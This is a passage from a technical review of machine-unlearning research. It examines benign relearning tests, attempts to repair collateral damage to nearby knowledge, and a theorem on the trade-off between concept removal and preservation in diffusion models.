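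Scoring general questions before and after relearning gives a clearer check. Ataee and Triantafillou did this with multiple-choice questions, though they trained on a sample of the forget data, not on harmless text. After gradient ascent, Zephyr-7B regained 16.5 points on the forget questions through relearning, but its general accuracy also rose, from 26.3% to 54.5%. Unlearning had badly damaged the model overall, and the extra training repaired much of that damage. For Llama-3.1-8B after RMU, relearning raised accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 32.9% to 69.4%, almost the original 69.8%, while general accuracy stayed at about 65%. A small sample of documents is unlikely to have taught the answers to hundreds of questions, so RMU had mostly suppressed the knowledge.

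A model that regains nothing hasn't necessarily forgotten more thoroughly. The same training brought back almost nothing in Llama-3.1-8B after gradient ascent, but gradient ascent had damaged the model too badly to tell whether any knowledge remained.

### Similar subject or similar sentences

In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue that BLUR's ranking of texts depends less on subject than it seems. BLUR trained on each text for one pass, so longer texts produced more training steps. When Yoon, Hong and colleagues used the same number of steps for every text and reported the highest score at any step, the advantage of the loosely related text largely disappeared. The middle grade of text often scored nearly as high, and on Harry Potter even filler did about as well.

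This correction takes the best of several fluctuating scores, which inflates every text's score and can hide real differences between texts. Unequal training also cannot explain the gap between the two more relevant texts on WMDP, because both had already received the same number of steps. Yoon and colleagues answer that the ranking of these two texts changes during training, with the biology text ahead after two steps.

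A separate problem is that the Harry Potter text contains the answers to two of the ten BLUR test questions that Yoon and colleagues print with it (Harry's birthday, and what Dumbledore left Ron in his will). Part of the rise from 0.291 to 0.491 may therefore come from the model learning answers from the text rather than recovering unlearned knowledge.

Their main experiment separates the subject of the relearning text from its form. They took a Llama-2-7b model that had learned all of TOFU, had it unlearn ten authors, and tested whether relearning would make it give those authors' full names again when asked, for example, who was born in Kuwait City on a certain date. The same-subject text contained other questions about the ten authors, such as their genres and awards. The same-form text contained full-name questions about authors the model was supposed to keep.

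To measure similarity of form, they counted the single-character edits needed to turn one string into the other:

$$\text{Sim}(s_1,s_2)=1-\frac{d(s_1,s_2)}{\max(|s_1|,|s_2|)}$$

Here *d* is the number of edits and |*s*| is the length of string *s*. Average similarity to the target questions was 0.23 for the same-subject text and 0.45 for the same-form text. The same-form text also scored much higher on two grammatical measures. The table gives the share of target questions for which the model produced the author's exact full name.

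| Training steps | Unlearned model, same subject | Unlearned model, same form | Retrained model, either text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| 23 | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| 35 | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| 47 | 0% | 70% | 0% |

This is stronger evidence than BLUR's because, as the last column shows, a retrained model never produced the names after either kind of training, so neither text supplied them. Judging by the percentages, there were probably only about ten target questions, but the difference between none and seven or eight is too large to be chance.

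The same-subject text did worse than one would expect, given that it repeatedly states the authors' names. One of its answers says that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City. But that sentence goes from the name to the birthplace, while the test goes from the birthplace to the name, and language models often fail to reverse a fact they have learned. Same-subject text in the tested direction might do better, but it would then contain the answer.

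### What the model had unlearned

Training on questions of the same form about other authors brings a name back because it restores the stock words that introduce the name. In TOFU, nearly all answers to name questions begin the same way, with words like "The full name of the author is". Yoon and colleagues found that unlearning made these words improbable faster than the names themselves. When they supplied the opening of the answer, the unlearned model completed it with the correct name about 90% of the time. Eldan and Russinovich had warned of the same problem with their example "My name is Harry".

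This finding also makes the two explanations of BLUR's results less distinct. The model still had the knowledge but had lost the ability to phrase an answer, and the knowledge reappeared when that ability returned. Restoring fluency can therefore reveal hidden knowledge, but only a comparison with a retrained model can establish whether any remained.

Yoon and colleagues tested the explanation by having GPT-4o reword the forget questions in many ways before unlearning. After 50 unlearning steps on the varied questions, training on same-form text no longer brought back any names, and neither did supplying the opening of the answer. The model's ROUGE score on TOFU's retain questions was also 0.41 instead of 0.10, so the uniform wording had been harming performance on material the model was supposed to keep. Models trained to refuse or to prefer "I don't know" recovered the names much faster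 than those unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO.

TOFU is an extreme case because its questions are so uniform. To test knowledge from original training, Yoon and colleagues made Llama-2-7b unlearn Harry Potter trivia. Training it on similarly worded trivia about other fictional worlds, such as Frodo Baggins's birthday, brought back good answers. Training it on BLUR's text about Harry Potter had little effect, although that text wholly or partly answers five of the ten questions in this test. But some scores rose above those of the original model. Llama-2-7b has no chat training, so the trivia may also have taught it how to answer a question. Yoon and colleagues did not give the original model the same training, which would have shown how much this contributed.

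### What remains of the claim about subject

These results show that closeness of subject alone doesn't determine how much knowledge comes back, but they don't show that subject is irrelevant. In *Beyond Forgetting*, training on text relevant to the WMDP forget data fully restored the lost knowledge in models unlearned with variants of RMU, while irrelevant text did not. Relevant text from one WMDP domain also restored knowledge in the other. The two domains, biology and computer security, have little subject matter in common, but the same unlearning run had suppressed both.

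The dot product covers all of this, since two texts can have aligned gradients because of their subject, their wording or the way a method changed the model. Yoon and colleagues measured gradients in their TOFU models and found that the same-form text's gradients were much closer to the target's for all three unlearning methods. Measuring distance by subject alone can therefore miss the text that most easily reverses unlearning. For example, the questions that restored the names came from TOFU's own retain data.

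A relearning test should vary subject and form separately by using four training texts. One matches the forget questions in both, one only in subject, one only in form, and one in neither. The evaluator should train on each text for the same number of steps and report scores throughout training, not just the highest or last. TOFU suits this test well because evaluators can compare the unlearned model with one retrained without the forget set. When there is no retrained model, as with WMDP, a rise in the forget score is easiest to interpret if the model answered fluently before the extra training and its scores on general questions stay the same.

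## Whether training on nearby data repairs the damage

Including knowledge close to the forget set in the retain data may repair collateral damage, but it may also bring back what the model should forget, so an evaluator has to check any repair for both effects. Researchers have tried changing the training prompts, how often training uses each retain item, the direction of the training steps, and the retain data itself.

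### Putting both kinds of question in one training prompt

Most methods train on one question at a time, and the resulting models do badly when a prompt contains two. *SEPS* addresses this with mixed-prompt training. Each training prompt lists a retain question and a forget question, in either order, followed by numbered answers. One version, MP-IDK, trains the model to answer the retain question correctly and the forget question with "I don't know". The other, MP-ME, applies the ME method to the forget question and its answer, and keeps predictions on the rest of the prompt close to the original model's.

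The table compares the TOFU results of MP-IDK with those of refusal training plus AP, the best of the earlier methods. The utility and forgetting scores come from single questions, and the separability score (SEPS) comes from combined questions.

| Authors to forget | Method | Utility | Forgetting | Separability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Refusal training + AP | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| 2 | MP-IDK | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
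| 10 | Refusal training + AP | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| 10 | MP-IDK | 0.23 | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| 20 | Refusal training + AP | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| 20 | MP-IDK | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.26 |

MP-IDK is much better at telling forget questions from retain questions in pairs, in every version of the task. The paper describes the harm to results on single questions as slight, which is fair for two authors but not for more. With ten authors, the ROUGE score on single retain questions fell to 0.08, although a language model that graded the same answers gave them 0.58. With 20 authors, the model revealed far more when asked a single forget question. The grader gave its answers 0.40, against 0.05 for refusal training plus AP.

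MP-ME gained less. Its separability with two authors was 0.18, compared with at most 0.04 for earlier methods that don't train a fixed refusal. With 20 authors it was only 0.07, no better than NPO with retain training. MP-ME performs poorly when the forget question comes first, probably because the retain answer follows the true forget answer during training but follows the noise the model has just produced when the model is used.

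Both versions were trained only on pairs of questions, but they still separated the questions in prompts with up to eight. That test used the two-author task, and all its forget questions came from the forget data, so it shows that the skill extends to longer lists but not whether it extends to new facts. Like other tests with combined questions, it also doesn't measure whether the model retains related facts.

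### Training more often on the closest items

Adaptive neighborhood sampling, from *What Should LLMs Forget* (October 2026), uses the same retain data but draws on the closest items more often. It is part of KARU, a reinforcement learning method, in which a model writes answers and training strengthens the choices that earn rewards. On forget questions, words that state the unwanted fact lose a point and words of refusal gain one. The rewards are reversed on retain questions. KARU also makes the model less certain at the point where the unwanted fact would appear.

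Before this training starts, the method ranks all *N* retain items by their distance from the forget set inside the model. It then samples each item in proportion to a weight:

$$w = 1+\beta\,\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{\text{rank}}{\alpha N}\right)$$

Here α is the share of items that count as near and β is the largest extra weight. Suppose there are 1,000 retain items, α is 0.1 and β is 3. The closest item has a weight of almost 4, the 50th has 2.5, and all items from the 100th onwards have 1. The nearest hundred items then supply about 22% of the retain examples instead of 10%.

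The researchers tested the weighting on RWKU with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO. They compared KARU with and without the weighting and kept the rest of the method the same. Scores are ROUGE-L recall from 0 to 100. The adversarial questions are one of three groups in the forget score.

| Model | Forget | Adversarial forget questions | Near |
|---|---|---|---|
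| Original | 76.9 | 74.7 | 87.6 |
| PPO, equal weights | 24.0 | 26.8 | 61.6 |
| PPO, near items weighted | 23.7 | 32.5 | 67.7 |
| GRPO, equal weights | 22.1 | 31.5 | 65.3 |
| GRPO, near items weighted | 22.6 | 34.0 | 71.1 |

The weighting recovered about 6 points of near knowledge with both algorithms, roughly a quarter of the loss from unlearning. The overall forget score hardly changed, but scores on adversarial questions rose by 5.7 and 2.5 points, while those on plain questions fell. Adversarial questions are the better test of whether a model retains a fact, so some forgotten knowledge may have returned with the near knowledge. The table gives no margins of error, and differences of a few points could be noise.

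Increasing the weight on near items helps only up to a point. In tests on four parts of RWKU, raising β too far weakened forgetting, as expected from the gradient account. Raising α too far made the weighting less selective, because increasingly distant items counted as near.

### Restoring the neighbours in a second stage

In *Machine Unlearning Under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (March 2026), Cheng, Li and colleagues carry out forgetting and repair in separate stages. Their main test uses an image classifier that sorts CIFAR-100 photographs into 20 broad groups of five classes each. The classifier has to forget the aquarium fish class. The other four fish classes form the near set, and the remaining 95 classes form the distant set.

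The first stage raises the loss on the forget images while holding the loss on the distant images at its original value. It leaves out the near images because their gradients would conflict with the forgetting. The second stage trains on the near images, but removes from each step the part that would change the average loss on the forget or distant images, so to a first approximation the repair changes neither loss.

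This safeguard has a loophole. If four forget images each have a loss of 5, a series of steps could change the losses to 0, 5, 5 and 10. The average is still 5, but the model now recognises the first image. Cheng and colleagues saw this happen, because training on the near images lowered the loss on the forget images most like them. They therefore also measure how far the whole set of losses has shifted, using the Wasserstein-2 distance:

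$$W_2=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\bar a_i-\bar b_i)^2}$$

Here *a* is the list of losses after the first stage and *b* is the list of current losses, each sorted from smallest to largest. In the example, the distance is about 3.5, although the average hasn't changed. The repair steps must now avoid changing a combination of this distance and the average loss.

Without the distance term, accuracy on the forget images used in training rose from 0% to 18.9% during the repair. But accuracy on new near images was also higher without the term, at 87.0% instead of 78.2%, so better forgetting still came with some loss of near knowledge.

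The table gives accuracy on new test items, in percent, before and after unlearning in four tasks.

| Task | Forget | Near | Distant |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, aquarium fish | 90.0 → 2.3 | 80.0 → 78.2 | 85.3 → 81.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet, dogs among mammals | 89.4 → 3.1 | 95.0 → 91.3 | 93.3 → 88.9 |
| ToxiGen, toxic sentences about LGBTQ people | 78.1 → 14.3 | 95.5 → 85.9 | 85.6 → 85.2 |
| CelebA, faces of one description | 81.4 → 25.5 | 89.9 → 75.1 | 90.8 → 92.4 |

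The repair worked very well on the fish. Another method, DELETE, removed aquarium fish just as thoroughly and scored 82.1% on the distant classes, but only 2.8% on the other fish. Averaged over all 99 retained classes, DELETE would score about 79% and Cheng and colleagues' method about 81%, so an overall retain score would almost hide the difference.

The repair was less complete on ToxiGen and CelebA, where near accuracy fell by about 10 points and about 15 points, respectively. ToxiGen is the only language task, and its model labels sentences as toxic or normal rather than writing text. The model had learned to label every sentence about LGBTQ people normal, and it had to unlearn this for the toxic sentences while still labeling the harmless ones normal. In CelebA, the near faces belong to the same class as the forget faces and differ only in age or glasses.

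Cheng and colleagues define success as the lowest possible accuracy on the forget set, not as matching the behaviour of a retrained model. Guessing among 20 groups would give 5% accuracy, so at 2.3% the classifier puts aquarium fish in the wrong group more often than chance would. A model retrained on the other four kinds of fish would probably still recognise many aquarium fish as fish. For data removal, the method therefore forgets too much, and the results don't show how well it would protect the neighbours if the target were the retrained model's accuracy.

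### Training on the failures themselves

Ko and colleagues tried to repair the damage they had found in models unlearned with LLMU. They first took an unlearned model that gave no harmful answers and trained it further on two groups of harmless prompts: the near prompts and the failures from their automated search. They did this once with ordinary training and once with a KL penalty, then ran a new search on each resulting model.

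| Model | Harmful answers | Mean score on near prompts | Newly found prompts with the lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| After LLMU | 0% | 3.5 | 89.4% |
| Repaired with ordinary training | 10% | 7.5 | 65.5% |
| Repaired with a KL penalty | 90% | 7.2 | 15.0% |

Both repairs brought the near score back to about the original 7.3. But with the KL penalty, the model again gave harmful answers to 90% of the forget questions. The filter had removed prompts that the forget data might help to answer, so the training prompts probably didn't teach the model those answers. Training the model to match its original predictions on harmless prompts apparently undid most of the unlearning. Ordinary training undid much less of it, but a new search still found many prompts that the model couldn't answer.

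For the second repair, Ko and colleagues started again from the original model and changed the retain data. LLMU had used 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Ko and colleagues replaced 700 of these with 600 failures from the search and 100 near prompts, unlearned until no harmful answers remained, and searched for new failures. They did this for three rounds, drawing on the newly found failures each time. The mean score on near prompts was 3.5 before the repair and 6.1, 2.4 and 4.7 in the three rounds. The newly found prompts scored about 1.1 in each round.

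Ko and colleagues conclude that restoring lost knowledge either brings back harmful content or creates new gaps. The first outcome is well supported, but the second is harder to establish because a search that keeps only failures can't show whether there are more or fewer gaps than before, or whether the repair caused them. The swings in the near score may also be due to chance, since repeated LLMU runs in a similar experiment varied by about 2 points.

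The first round went better than this conclusion suggests in one respect, because the benefit reached prompts that the model had not trained on. Of the 161 near prompts, 100 were in the new retain data and 61 were not. Among the 100, the number of answers with the lowest score fell from 39 to 12. Subtracting these from the totals for all 161 gives a fall from about 23 to about 1 among the other 61. But all 161 prompts came from keywords in the same 50 harmful examples, so many of the 61 probably closely resembled prompts in the training data.

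### Keeping some near questions out of training

Once a model has been trained on a near question, a correct answer to that question no longer shows that near knowledge survived. The model may have lost the surrounding knowledge and relearned only that answer. A repaired model needs to be tested on near questions that the developer has not used for training or for choosing settings.

The strength of the evidence from a held-out set depends on how the set differs from the training data. Rewordings of the same questions test only whether the model has memorised the phrasing. Questions about new facts test whether the protection spreads within a topic. The strongest test uses questions about nearby topics that are absent from the training data, written by a different person or model from different sources. If one program writes both sets, they will probably share stock phrases, and these phrases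 alone can bring answers back, as in the relearning test on TOFU.

| Attempt | Near data used in the repair | Data used to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed prompts | TOFU retain questions | The same sets of questions |
| Adaptive neighborhood sampling | Retain items, weighted by closeness | RWKU near questions, with no statement on whether they overlap |
| Two-stage repair | Training images of four fish classes | New images of the same four classes |
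| Ko and colleagues' repairs | Near prompts and found failures | The near prompts again, plus a new search |

None of the four studies used a near set built by a separate procedure. *SEPS* also chose between five and ten rounds of training using a score that included separability, so the test influenced the settings. Cheng and colleagues come closest to a proper hold-out because their test images are new. They could go further by using three classes of fish for the repair and testing on the fourth. Ko and colleagues' new searches produce new prompts, but they return only failures.

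An evaluator should split the near topics into training and test sets at random, before ranking them by distance. If the developer trains on the closest items and tests on the rest, the test items will be farther from the forget set and would have lost less accuracy even without the repair. Suppose unlearning lowers accuracy on near questions from 98% to 47%, and a repair then raises it to 90% on the training topics and 55% on the held-out topics. The 8-point gain on the held-out topics is a better guide to what users will notice than the 43-point gain on the training topics.

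### Whether overlap sets a limit

All four attempts gave up some forgetting or some retained knowledge, so perhaps no method can avoid this. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, September 2026) presents a theorem to that effect for diffusion models, which produce an image from a text prompt by removing noise step by step.

Suppose a model should stop drawing horses but still draw donkeys. Each prompt that yields a horse produces a set of activations at a chosen layer, which the theorem treats as a point in space. These points, with a margin around them, make up the horse region *H*. If *O* is the combined region of all other concepts, the entanglement coefficient is the share of the horse region's volume that overlaps with it:

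$$\kappa=\frac{\text{vol}(H\cap O)}{\text{vol}(H)}$$

Removal is robust to degree ε if no prompt yields a horse with a probability above ε, even one that only mentions a jockey at a racetrack. The preservation error γ is the average distance by which unlearning moves the activations for prompts about other concepts. The theorem states that

$$\gamma \ge \frac{\kappa\,(1-\varepsilon)}{L}$$

The first assumption is that moving the activations by a distance *d* changes the probability of a concept appearing in the image by at most *L* times *d*, where *L* is a constant. If a prompt always yielded a horse and now does so with a probability of at most ε, its activations must have moved by at least (1 − ε)/*L*. The second assumption is that robust removal moves all activations in the horse region by at least some fixed distance. Other concepts occupy a share κ of that region, so their activations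 move too. If ε is 0.1 and *L* is 0.01, the average shift is at least 72 when κ is 0.8, but only 18 when κ is 0.2.

The result depends mostly on the second assumption. This assumption applies to any prompt whose activations fall in the horse region, including some donkey prompts, so it presupposes that no method can move the horse prompts without also moving those donkey prompts. Wang and colleagues checked the assumption on six existing methods. One of them, TRUST, moved the activations by an average of 15.8 for horses, 8.8 for neighbouring concepts and 3.1 for unrelated ones. This supports the assumption for current methods, but a new method might behave differently.

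There are other gaps between the theorem and practical damage. Wang and colleagues estimated *L* by varying prompts in the original model, while the proof compares the original model with the unlearned one. The proof also needs a regularity assumption, because a concept can occupy much of the horse region even if few of its prompts land there. *L* sets a maximum on how much a shift in activations can change an image, but no minimum, so donkey activations could shift while the model still draws good donkeys.

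Wang and colleagues tested whether the trade-off appears in images by running 13 methods on Stable Diffusion v1.4, with dogs, bears, horses, cats and castles as targets. The table shows six of them. Removal is the share of images without the target when the prompt names it, and preservation is accuracy on neighbouring concepts relative to the original model, both in percent.

| Method | Removal | Preservation of neighbours |
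|---|---|---|
| UCE | 80.6 | 88.6 |
| SEOT | 82.6 | 85.1 |
| TRUST | 94.2 | 76.4 |
| CPE | 99.6 | 71.9 |
| SLD | 99.6 | 58.8 |
| STEREO | 99.8 | 18.0 |

No method exceeded both 90% on removal and 80% on preservation, not even TRUST and CPE, which were designed to protect other concepts. Yet CPE preserved four times as much as STEREO with almost equal removal, so most of STEREO's damage was avoidable.

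The damage also grew with the estimated κ. STEREO preserved 32.0% of neighbouring concepts for castles, where κ was 0.27, and 1.8% for dogs, where it was 0.89. The trend was much weaker with five more targets and four methods, where average preservation fell from 65.0% to 58.8% as κ rose from 0.37 to 0.83.

The estimate of κ depends on the model and on the step at which researchers measure it. For castles, it was 0.27 halfway through the drawing process and 0.77 at an earlier step. In a newer model, SDXL, it was 0.72. The order of the targets was more stable, so κ is better for ranking targets within one model than for predicting the amount of damage.

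Applying the theorem to language models would require new definitions and new evidence. Deciding whether an image contains a horse is fairly easy, but a language model can state a fact in many wordings, or while answering a different question. The activations also change with every word the model writes, so someone would have to choose where to measure the regions. Measurement is already a problem for some image models. In FLUX, which processes text and image together, the closest available estimate of overlap was near 1 even for unrelated concepts.

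The smoothness assumption would need testing too. In Peleg and colleagues' experiment, a single capital letter determined whether an unlearned model wrote gibberish. If small shifts in the activations can change the answer that much, *L* is large and the minimum damage the theorem guarantees is very small. Wybitul and colleagues found that less entangled language models usually suffered less harm, which suggests a similar trade-off in text but doesn't establish a minimum. Chen and colleagues' threshold for gradients comes closer to doing so and needs no concept regions, but it covers only a single training step.
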